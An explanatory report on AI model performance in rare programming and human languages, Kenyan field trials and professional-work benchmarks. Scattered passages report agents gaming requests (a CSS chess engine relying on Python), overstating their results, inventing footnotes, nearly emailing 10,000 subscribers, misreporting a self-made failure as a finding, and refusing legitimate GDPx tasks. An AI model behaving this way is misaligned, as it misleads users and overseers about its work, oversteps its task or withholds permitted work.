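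They concede that their evidence doesn't prove that scarcity is the cause. As a better experiment, they suggest inventing a small language and varying how much of it appears in a model's training data. A developer could run this experiment cheaply on a small model, much as Renduchintala and Bhatia did with grammar.

The studies are also an uncertain guide to how well models would handle unfamiliar languages at work. Many companies have private languages and file formats that no public model has been trained on. These are usually far less awkward than Brainfuck because they were designed for practical use. But Brainfuck's complete rules fit on a page, and its interpreter never gives misleading results. A company's manual may be ten years out of date, and there may be no way to test a change to its payroll software without running the actual payroll.

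### Chess programs in 17 languages

The EsoLang-Bench problems are small exercises. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, studied a much larger task, writing *chess engines* (programs that play chess). Between February and April 2026, Acher asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write engines across 17 languages, including Java, Rust, the old business language COBOL, the typesetting language TeX and Brainfuck. Acher installed missing tools, passed on error messages and asked for stronger play, but gave no advice about chess or program design.

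The agents produced at least one working chess engine in every language. For several languages, including TeX, APL and Icon, Acher and Jézéquel searched for an earlier public engine of similar scope and found none. If none existed, the agents could not have copied one, but they could have translated the ideas from another language. Chess programming has a large public literature, and the agents used the same basic design in almost every language.

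The choice of language still affected how well the engines played. Acher and Jézéquel had the engines play a common set of opponents and rated them on the Elo scale, where a player 400 points ahead can expect to score about ten points out of eleven. The best Java engine reached 2,096 and the best Rust engine written from scratch reached 1,989. No engine in a specialised, old or esoteric language reached 1,700. The APL engine got 686 and the SQL engine 523.

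Thin training data is only one possible reason that a chess engine written by an agent in a rare language plays worse. An engine plays better when it can examine more positions, so a slow language makes it weaker even if the code is perfect. The researchers had an agent translate the best Java engine into Rust and COBOL. The Rust version scored 1,922 and the COBOL version 1,404, though both followed the same design. The agent may have written worse COBOL than Rust, but even a perfect COBOL translation would probably have been weaker.

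Cost also varied with the language, though less consistently. At a uniform price for computing, a first engine in a mainstream language typically cost between $2 and $30 and took a handful of prompts. In the harder languages, engines often cost $60 to $480 and took 25 to 50 prompts, many of them about errors. There were many exceptions, including a TeX engine that cost under $8 and a C++ engine that cost $114. Acher and Jézéquel don't claim that the languages caused the differences, because Acher decided when to stop each session and set no common budget, and some languages had only one attempt.

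A capability gap of this kind seems more likely to raise the price a user pays than to prevent the agent from doing the job. Suppose a company needs a small program that would cost $20 in Java, but its old system accepts only COBOL. If the agent charges $200 for the COBOL version, that may still be far less than a COBOL programmer would charge. The gap would rule out the agent only if the result were too slow or nobody could check it.

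Checking is a problem because some agents met the request in a way that defeated its purpose. When Acher asked for an engine in CSS, a language for styling web pages, Codex at first used CSS to draw the board and relied on an existing Python library for the chess. In Rust, it also imported a library to handle the rules of the game. One of the two Brainfuck engines kept some of its logic in Python. The agent writing the other argued against this when Acher raised the possibility, and kept every chess decision in Brainfuck. Its engine looks only three half-moves ahead and rated 578 in the agent's own tests.

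Moving the work to a familiar language was a good solution on EsoLang-Bench, where the final program still had to be in Brainfuck. With these chess engines, it sometimes gave the user a different product from the one requested, and a user who played only a few games against the CSS engine would not have noticed.

The agents' own reports of success were also unreliable. Most agents that estimated their engine's strength overestimated it, often by 200 points or more. The largest overestimate was for an engine in assembly language, which its agent rated at 2,481 and the independent tournament rated at 1,403. The main causes were too few games and too little thinking time per move. Agents made the same mistake in C++ and Rust, so scarce training data doesn't explain it. But few customers know APL well enough to inspect the code themselves, as a customer who knows Rust could with a Rust engine.

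### Games without instructions

In all of these experiments, only the language was new. The problems were standard exercises or a well-known game, and the agent knew exactly what it had to produce. An agent that has to discover its task faces a different kind of novelty.

Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 video games test whether models can handle tasks that their training data barely covers, because a player has to work out the rules by pressing buttons and watching what happens. Models were struggling with the games in March 2026, but later that year OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, so sceptics can no longer cite the test as something that leading models can't do.

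How well the score measures the model's ability to learn depends on how the model was trained. If the games were new to it, it worked out their rules as it played, which Chollet said models could hardly do. If it had practised on thousands of similar games, it may have learned habits that help in such games, as people who play a lot of them do. In 2024, Chollet raised the same objection about his first ARC test.

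Even on the more impressive reading, games differ from most work. A game responds to every move immediately, and a wrong move has no consequences outside it. A new employee also has to infer unwritten rules, such as which customers expect a telephone call, but may get only one clue a month. A model could be excellent at learning from immediate feedback and still have little opportunity to use that ability in such a job.

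### New mathematics

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is evidence against the stronger claim that models can produce nothing beyond their training data. Nobody had written a solution before, so the chain of reasoning as a whole must have been new, even if every step used a known method.

Most people who want something new from a model, such as a contract for an unusual deal or a repair plan for an odd old house, want known methods combined in a new way. A sceptic can reasonably call this working within the data, but a model limited to the data in that sense could still give these people what they want.

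The proof does not show that models do well where training data is thin. The question may have been open, but mathematics has centuries of published work, and developers have given models a great deal of practice in it. The result therefore does not affect the first step of the argument against usefulness, which is that performance rises and falls with coverage.

Automatic checking also makes rare successes useful in mathematics. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and the checker will pick it out. Without a checker, the user would have 5,000 plausible arguments, about five of them correct, and no practical way to tell which.

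Sharma and Chopra cite a 2026 experiment by Feng and colleagues, who gave 700 problems to an agent based on Google's Gemini. The problems came from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which listed them all as open. The agent resolved 13. For eight of these, it found a solution that somebody had already published and the database had missed. The other five solutions seemed to be new.

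The same experiment produced both retrieval and apparent discovery, though retrieval was more common. Both were useful to the people who maintain the database. The agent had no answer for 687 of the 700 problems, but this did little harm because mathematicians could discard what failed. The same failure rate would be unacceptable in legal advice, where clients rely on each answer.

Many tasks that training data barely covers have little written about them and no quick way to check an answer. A small-town court may have unwritten preferences about how to file a claim, and the only way to learn whether a filing meets them is to submit it and wait six weeks. Even a model that can prove new theorems would need someone to tell it those preferences.

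## Human languages with little written data

A model's mistakes in Fijian are harder to catch than its mistakes in Brainfuck. An agent can run a faulty Brainfuck program, see it fail a test and try again, but Fijian text can't be run and tested this way. The user may not notice the mistake either, because people usually ask for a translation when they can't read one of the two languages. A Fijian speaker who can't read the English on a medicine label has no reason to doubt a fluent but wrong translation of it.

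Asking another model to check the text is only a partial solution. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested whether 53 models could tell if sentences in 30 languages were grammatical. Linguists had picked sentences that models were likely to misjudge, and the models flagged only 45% of the errors. They were much better at spotting ordinary mistakes. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.36 on the tricky sentences and 0.94 on ordinary ones. A grammatical sentence can also be factually wrong, for example by giving the wrong dose.

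A programmer can also avoid Brainfuck without losing anything, whereas people can't easily change the language they grew up with. If a model is bad at a language, that affects all its speakers and can affect everything they ask about, from tax to cooking.

### How large the gap is

*Global PIQA* (2025) is a test of everyday knowledge. One part has the same 103 questions in 131 language varieties, with four possible answers to each, so guessing would score 25%. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best score was at least 90% in all but six of the varieties. Four of those six are Nigerian languages, and the best scores in them were 66% in Urhobo, 60% in Isoko, 37% in Idoma and 33% in Ekpeye.

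Some of this gap may come from the questions. The researchers wrote them in English, had Gemini translate them and asked native speakers to correct the translations. Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east and west, so the researchers dropped two questions from that version, and others may fit the language badly. But the native speakers confirmed that the remaining questions and answers made sense. They had to change about 274 characters per question in Ekpeye and 209 in Idoma, compared with an average of 25 across all the languages, so Gemini evidently wrote these two languages badly too.

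Burkert and colleagues, who work for a language-services company, tested translation too. Each model translated a set of difficult English sentences into another language and back, and three judge models compared the result with the original. A score of 1 means that all the meaning survived. German averaged 0.88 across all the models, Guarani 0.31, Quechua 0.30 and Fijian 0.29. Across 29 languages, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of a language's share of web text was 0.86. This is strong evidence that performance falls as coverage falls, although some of the languages may also be harder to translate. The method can miss errors, because a bad translation into Fijian can come back as good English if the model's two mistakes cancel out.

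The ranking of languages also depends on the task. In *AfrIFact* (2026), GPT-5.2, given the relevant evidence, checked factual claims correctly 97.5% of the time in English and 81.9% of the time on average in ten African languages. It did worst in Swahili, at 71.2%. But the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) lists Swahili among the languages in which an older model, Gemini 2.0, sorted texts by topic about as well as it did in English. A model's score on one task is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do other tasks in the same language.

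The gap is narrowing. When Burkert and colleagues compared models by release date, the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 in the ten worst-covered languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 in the best-covered languages, so the difference shrank from 0.49 to 0.34. This is partly because German and French had little room to improve, but the best recent models reached about 0.74 in the worst-covered group.

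Anthropic's figures show an even larger change. *Multilingual support* reports that Claude Fable 5.2's score in Yoruba on a broad multiple-choice exam is 98.5% of its score in English, and that the figure for the cheaper Haiku 5.5 is 87.0%. An older version of the page gave 80.3% for Opus 4.1 and 52.7% for Haiku 4.5. The two versions use different translations of the exam, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a change of translation is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. However, the table covers only 15 languages, of which Yoruba has the lowest scores, and choosing an answer in Yoruba is easier than writing a clear letter in it.

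Cheap models and models that people can run on their own computers are further behind. Gemma 4 31B, the best open model in the *Global PIQA* comparison, averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages. *LoWAgent* (2026), a test of agents that use websites, also found that open models' performance dropped much more outside English than that of GPT-6 or Gemini. People who can't afford the best models may therefore face a much larger gap between languages than the headline scores suggest.

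Speakers of these languages may also pay more for the same text. Most developers charge by the token, and *The African Language Tax* (2026) found that one of OpenAI's tokenisers uses about 7.4 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English. Gemma 4's tokeniser uses only 2.5 times as many, so much of the extra cost comes from the developer's choices rather than the language.

### Speakers and web pages

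A language can have many speakers and still have little text online. In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) gave two older models 150 writing tasks in each of two West African languages, Hausa and Fongbe. They used software to identify the language of each answer. GPT-4o Mini always wrote in Hausa when asked to, but when asked for Fongbe, it wrote mainly in Fongbe only 53% of the time. On tasks with strict rules, such as not mixing languages, this rose to 88%.

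Even those answers may not have been good Fongbe. Written Fongbe uses accents to mark tone, which distinguishes words such as *kó* ("harvest") and *kò* ("build"). A program that identifies text as Fongbe can't check whether the writer chose the right word.

Adjovi and colleagues think the difference between the languages comes from how much text each has online, since the BBC and Voice of America publish in Hausa, while very little is online in Fongbe. That is plausible, but Hausa also has about 80 million speakers and Fongbe about 2 million, so this comparison can't show whether the difference comes from the amount of online text or the number of speakers.

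The figures Burkert and colleagues collected more clearly separate a language's number of speakers from its share of web text. Arabic has about 370 million speakers and Polish 40 million, but Polish has three times Arabic's share of web text. Finnish and Thai have the same share, though Thai has 70 million speakers and Finnish 5.5 million. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers, but the researchers put it in their worst-covered group because people in the Philippines mostly write in English online.

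Maltese has one of the smallest shares of web text in the study, yet it scored about 0.74 in translation. Burkert and colleagues suggest this is because Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which has supported it and helped produce carefully translated text. A government that wants models to work in its language might therefore get further by publishing good translations than by waiting for people to write more online.

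### What a model knows and what it can express

A model may have learned more about a language than is apparent in conversation. Chen and Jumelet tested this in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), using a multilingual counterpart of the BLiMP grammar test covering 101 languages. One pair of sentences in the test is "Many details remain to be worked out" and "Many details remains to be worked out". They compared the probabilities each model gave the two sentences, and also asked the model in English which one was correct, telling it to reply with 1 or 2.

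The chat version of Llama 3 gave the correct sentence a higher probability 79% of the time, but chose it only 57% of the time when asked which sentence was correct. It had learned a good deal of grammar that it couldn't use to answer the question. Gemma 4 scored higher when asked (82%) than by probability (76%), so this weakness depends heavily on the model.

Chen and Jumelet mostly found that models have little hidden knowledge of poorly covered languages for better prompts to bring out. Before post-training, the largest model in each of six families, scored by the probabilities it assigned, averaged 98% in the seven best-covered languages and 65% in the 36 worst-covered, where guessing would get 50%. The 65% figure is slightly misleading because the 36 include Gothic and Hittite, which nobody speaks any more.

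Post-training made the grammar worse, and poorly covered languages usually suffered most. Chen and Jumelet express the loss as a share of what the model knew beyond guessing:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5).

In English, the largest Gemma 3 model started at 99.2% and lost 3.0 points, or about 6% of its 49.2 points above chance (50%). In Hebrew, it started at 92.2% and lost 7.9 points, or about 19% of its 42.2 points above chance. The average loss across languages ranged from 1.4% for one family to 30.9% for another, so developers can probably avoid much of it.

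Adding a short sentence in the same language before each test sentence, such as "This is a sentence in German" written in German, improved scores, most of all in poorly covered languages. Across all languages and chat models, the average rose from 78.3% to 80.6%, or to 80.1% when the added sentence was in English, so naming the language seems to have mattered more than writing in it. The study covers only one kind of grammar, in open models with their reasoning turned off, so it doesn't show how much ability such tests miss in the best commercial models.

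Users can't rely on a model to list every language it can handle. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), GPT-5.4 left Balinese off its list of languages and Claude Opus 4.6 left off Akan, yet each translated a sentence from the language it had omitted. A Balinese speaker who relied on that list might have given up on a tool that worked. Developers, on the other hand, can overstate what their models cover. *Left Behind* (2026) tested several models in Kazakh and Mongolian, and the only one designed to cover many languages did worst, answering in a related but wrong language.

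### Borrowing from other languages

Models can do better in a language than the amount of text in it would suggest because of *transfer*, in which training in one language improves performance in another. For example, a model that has learned from English text how malaria spreads needs only enough Yoruba to understand a question about it and phrase the answer. Transfer probably explains much of Fable 5.2's high score in Yoruba.

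Transfer doesn't always work well. The models in *Left Behind* scored 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. Using a better-covered language as a bridge helped some models but did little for those that already worked through English internally.

It also can't supply facts that nobody has written down in any language. Another part of *Global PIQA* has questions that native speakers wrote about their own foods, customs and daily life. The best score in Lingala was 92% on the translated questions but 72% on these local ones, even though the local questions had two possible answers instead of four. The local questions may have been harder, but the result is what one would expect if the models had learned Lingala reasonably well and knew less about its speakers' lives.

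### One grammar book

Thousands of languages have almost no text online, but linguists have written a dictionary and a grammar for more than half of the world's languages. In *Machine Translation from One Book* (2024), Tanzer and colleagues put a 500-page grammar of Kalamang in the prompt. They chose Kalamang, which linguists had documented so recently that it wasn't in the models' training data. The models could then translate simple sentences to and from English. This looked like a remarkable case of in-context learning, because the models seemed to have learned a language from a textbook.

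Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, doubted that the model was using the grammar. The grammar book contains explanations and more than a thousand Kalamang sentences with English translations. The researchers separated the two and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored its translations of 100 sentences on a scale of 0 to 100, based on how closely the letters and words matched a correct translation.

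| In the prompt | Approximate length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with each word explained | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the examples, which make up less than a fifth of the book. The explanations helped, but they added at most 0.7 points to the better set of examples. For translation into Kalamang, a prompt of about 800 words of example sentences scored 38.9, higher than the whole book. Aycock and colleagues also trained a small translation model on the examples, and it scored within 0.2 points of Gemini with the book.

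They found similar results for Nepali and Guarani, where the examples alone beat the full book by up to 4 points. In the Brainfuck experiment, too, working code generally helped far more than written advice.

Gemini 1.5 Flash is old, and a newer model might make better use of the explanations. But *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested models on artificial grammars much simpler and more regular than real ones, with no example translations, and still found that they struggled when the grammar was large or the script unfamiliar.

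A community with a small budget would do better to pay speakers to translate sentences before paying a linguist to explain the grammar. The scores in the table are still low, and none of these prompts would make a model safe for translating a medicine label into Kalamang.

### Field trials in Kenya

Benchmarks can't show whether people are better off with a model than without one. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with three years of training often see patients on their own. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) describes a 2025 trial of a tool called AI Consult in 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private company in and around Nairobi. AI Consult used GPT-4o to read the officers' notes as they typed and warn them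 about possible mistakes.

The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers found that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference could easily have been due to chance. They estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

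However, when experts reviewed 2,000 of the officers' visits, the odds that they approved of the treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. The tool cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. An earlier study at the same company, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, but no clear difference in how patients said they were doing.

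Advice about running a business had more uneven effects. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs and gave a random group an assistant based on GPT-4. The later published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found no clear average effect on revenues and profits. But entrepreneurs who were already doing well gained just over 15%, while those doing badly did about 8% worse. According to Otis and colleagues, the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out.

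English is an official language of Kenya, and both tools probably worked mainly in English, so the trials provide little evidence about what happens when a model is bad at the user's language. They are better tests of whether a model has enough information about local conditions, since most medical training data comes from richer countries. Penda's tool was also instructed to follow Kenya's treatment guidelines, which would have filled part of that gap.

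### When no expert is available

This evidence may mean that even a weak tool is most valuable where people have nobody else to ask. A clinical officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heart made an unusual sound. She said that she would have missed the problem "on any other day", but AI Consult prompted her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. In a hospital with many doctors, somebody else might have caught it. The trial's researchers similarly suggest that the tool might help more in places with lower standards than Penda, which already audits its clinics carefully.

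The other reading is that people without an expert are also the least able to notice bad advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a separate study of a decision-support tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, where the model gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians fully or partly followed the harmful advice in 59% of those cases, or about 46 visits in every 1,000. A later review found that no patient had suffered as a result, but these patients had a trained person in the room, which somebody using a chatbot at home would not have.

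The clinic trial complicates this second reading. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious kind of alert. They considered its advice unsafe or inappropriate in only 42, but thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 716. In these cases, officers therefore erred more often by not fully following reasonable advice than by following bad advice.

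The business experiment is better evidence of harm, because the struggling entrepreneurs probably needed advice most and yet did worse with it. Together, the trials suggest that a weak tool is more likely to help someone with some training and no senior colleague than someone with no training. Both trials used models that are now old. Newer ones should give better advice, but that wouldn't necessarily help people choose which parts to act on.

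Whether the tool helps also depends on what people would have done without it. Suppose sick people get the right treatment 40% of the time when they choose it themselves, 70% of the time when they use an app in their language, and 95% of the time when they go to a clinic an hour away. With the app, 30 more of every 100 users who would have chosen for themselves get the right treatment, but 25 fewer of every 100 who would have gone to the clinic do. The app does more harm than good if more than about 55% of its users would otherwise have gone to the clinic.

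## How much real work models can do

Judging whether a model is broadly useful requires adding up its results across everything people want done, unlike judging an app for one illness, which has only one job. The total depends heavily on how much weight each task is given.

### The weighting problem

Suppose a small architecture practice tries a model on three kinds of task. The table shows how often the practice could use the result, followed by four measures of how much each kind of task matters.

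| Kind of task | Usable results | Share of tasks | Share of hours | Share of fees | Share of requests to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails and minutes | 90% | 70% | 20% | 5% | 95% |
| Drawings | 30% | 25% | 50% | 55% | 5% |
| Problems on site | 5% | 5% | 30% | 40% | 0% |

The model's success rate depends on how tasks are weighted, so enthusiasts and sceptics can both cite accurate figures. The rate is 71% if every task counts equally, about 35% if tasks are weighted by the hours they take, 23% if they are weighted by the fees they bring in, and 87% if they are weighted by how often people ask the model to do them.

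Hours are a sensible measure for estimating how much of the working day might change, and fees are sensible for deciding whether to invest. Both leave out unpaid tasks, such as appealing against a benefits decision. Fees also give little weight to people with little money, so Ekpeye speakers, whom models serve badly, would hardly affect the total. Weighting by need would fix this, but nobody has a good way to measure need across a whole economy.

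Current use is the easiest to measure, because AI companies have the records. It also makes models look best, because people stop giving a model the tasks it does badly. The architects never ask about problems on site, so the model's weakness there doesn't lower its score.

Real usage is lopsided in the same way. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, matched conversations with Anthropic's Claude to a US government list of job tasks. About 37% of the conversations involved computing and mathematical work, which employs about 3% of American workers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that only about 4% of ChatGPT messages were about programming and that more than 70% had nothing to do with paid work. The two studies sorted conversations differently, but most of the contrast probably comes from the products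 having different customers. An average weighted by use therefore partly reflects who uses a particular product.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that about 80% of US job tasks, weighted by working time, are exposed to either robots or language models. Tasks exposed to robots make up 34% of working hours, so language models must account for at least the other 46%. But exposure is a much weaker condition than a machine being able to do the task alone to a professional's standard. For example, the paper estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks, though mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks.

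People who design AI tests also have to choose a weighting, and they disagree about it. OpenAI's GDPval draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to the US economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call this kind of selection a mistake because AI's effects are so unevenly spread. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they think the best models matter most, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate. They expect "the first trillion dollars of AI revenue" to come from a few sectors that can make good use of the best models.

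That may be a good way to follow the progress of leading models, but it can't show whether they are broadly useful, because it excludes much of what most people do. The scores are also low because Kan and colleagues wanted very hard tasks, so that the test could distinguish between future models. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 has 16.4%, but Astra's score doesn't mean that it is useful for a fifth of legal work.

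### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which avoided the problem of choosing tasks for a whole economy. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three of his tasks. One was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 settings. Claude Code produced a working site, but its predictions were badly wrong. Another was to write an article from data he supplied. Ho made about 40 comments over two rounds, but the article still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again.

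The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two hours. One agent had trouble copying and pasting. Another transferred the main text but invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers. For each of the three tasks, Ho thought there was at most a 10% chance that a model could do it by the end of 2026.

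Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standards it sets for its staff.

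In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements for each task. Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met all of them. The requirements they met may have been the easy ones, so the models could be less than two-thirds of the way to doing the job. For example, models could suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

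In a trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which would have misled anyone who read only the write-up. In the design tasks, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but crammed far too much into a chart, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one.

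Results improved in November for only one of the two leading models. Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so asking a model whether its work was good enough would not have revealed these problems.

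Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Neither met the employee standard, so the contractor's work must have fallen short of it too. A company that pays a contractor for such an analysis might therefore be happy to use either model instead, but a company with an expert employee would not.

The finding that no model met the standard on any task understates what models can do. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove each task once models can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail.

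The tests also measure whether a model can replace an employee without supervision, which is only one way of being useful. Hong and colleagues point out that the drafts can help but that somebody has to find and fix each mistake. Whether an 82% draft saves time depends on how long that takes, as with the 20-step job. Eleven tasks from one unusual employer are a small sample, but a useful one because the graders knew exactly what they needed.

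Thin coverage explains the failures at analysing a particular data centre better than the failures at chart design, because the web has little text on how to do the first and plenty on how to design a clear chart. Models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis and worst on tasks that needed judgment. This fits Karpathy's view that models improve fastest where a computer can score their attempts.

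### What a single score leaves out

Epoch also publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score for each model. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra has about the same score, but the two models were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

The way the index works helps explain how this can happen. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

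1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with ability. Each model has only one *C*. Suppose one model scores 90% in mathematics and 70% in design, and another scores 70% in mathematics and 90% in design. If the two tests are equally difficult and informative, both models get the same *C*, and a design studio that chose between them by the index might as well toss a coin.

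Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared dozens of models on a range of standard tests. Three underlying dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation in their scores, and the most important was general ability. One would expect this if training gives models skills that carry over between tasks, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model is just a collection of separately memorised subjects.

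But scores on different tests can rise together without any shared ability. Shoe size is a good guide to vocabulary among children aged 3 to 15, because both grow with age, but it is nearly useless among ten-year-olds. Newer models are also better than older ones at almost everything, partly because developers have added data and practice in every field at once. A comparison that mixes old and new models, or small and large ones, will therefore find a strong common factor whatever the cause. That factor may be much less useful to a customer choosing between this month's best models, who are more like children of the same age.

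Differences between subjects matter more in that situation. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch's Greg Burnham (2025) found a second pattern in benchmark scores after general ability. Models at one end of this pattern, typically Claude models, were better at acting as agents and worse at mathematics and vision than their general ability would suggest. Jaeho Lee's breakdown of the index, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows a similar split among newer models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

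These differences are small, and the choice of test can reverse the order. Fable 5.2 is well ahead on Epoch's work, while Astra is ahead on GDPx. The order changes partly because safety filters sometimes stop both models from attempting GDPx tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues think it is debatable whether a refusal should count as a failure, but it should for a biologist who needs the task done.

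The common factor is therefore a reason to expect a much stronger model to do better on an untested task, but it doesn't show whether the result will be good enough to use.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two of the best-known tests of professional work give very different results. In one, GDPval, experts compare a model's work with that of an experienced professional without knowing which is which. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and the result is usually a document, spreadsheet or presentation. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that graders judged GPT-5.2's work at least as good as the professional's about 71% of the time. In February 2026, Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.6 probably did even better.

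By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed the firm's own version of GDPval among its additional tests, outside its main index.

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, the projects came from 358 verified freelancers on Upwork, covered 23 fields and were worth more than $144,000 in total. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

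GPT-5.2, which had matched the experts on GDPval, succeeded on 2.5% of these projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's result dates from July 2026, and Anthropic has since released two successors, so the best models may well do better now.

The length of the projects doesn't explain the difference, because models were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or try out a real-time game, both of which a skilled person can do quickly. Longer programming tasks tend to be harder for models, but a manager would be wrong to assume the same about these projects.

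The kind of work is a better explanation. The freelance projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animation and audio, in 72 file types. Many require operating professional software by looking at the screen and clicking, which was a particular weakness of models in early 2026. Ho cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the tasks models could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to use a computer visually. If the factor is 100, a model that could complete a five-hour programming task could complete only about three minutes of this kind of work.

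That weakness is shrinking. Epoch tests models on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game, which they play by clicking on the screen. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to finish the game to winning more than 90% of the time at its basic difficulty. They also did reasonably well on a sequel released in 2026, which they knew much less about, so they weren't just relying on advice they had read about the original. At the sequel's highest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games, while the best human players win about 95%.

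The Remote Labor Index also shows why clients have to check a model's work closely, since an attractive picture can make a job look finished when it isn't. One client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was a crude set of untextured shapes.

The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as a judge and found it too lenient. Although researchers had adjusted the agent to agree with people about older models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress, but a business that relied on it would accept a lot of bad work. OpenAI has the same problem on a smaller scale with GDPval, where its automatic grader agrees with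 experts about five percentage points less often than experts agree with each other.

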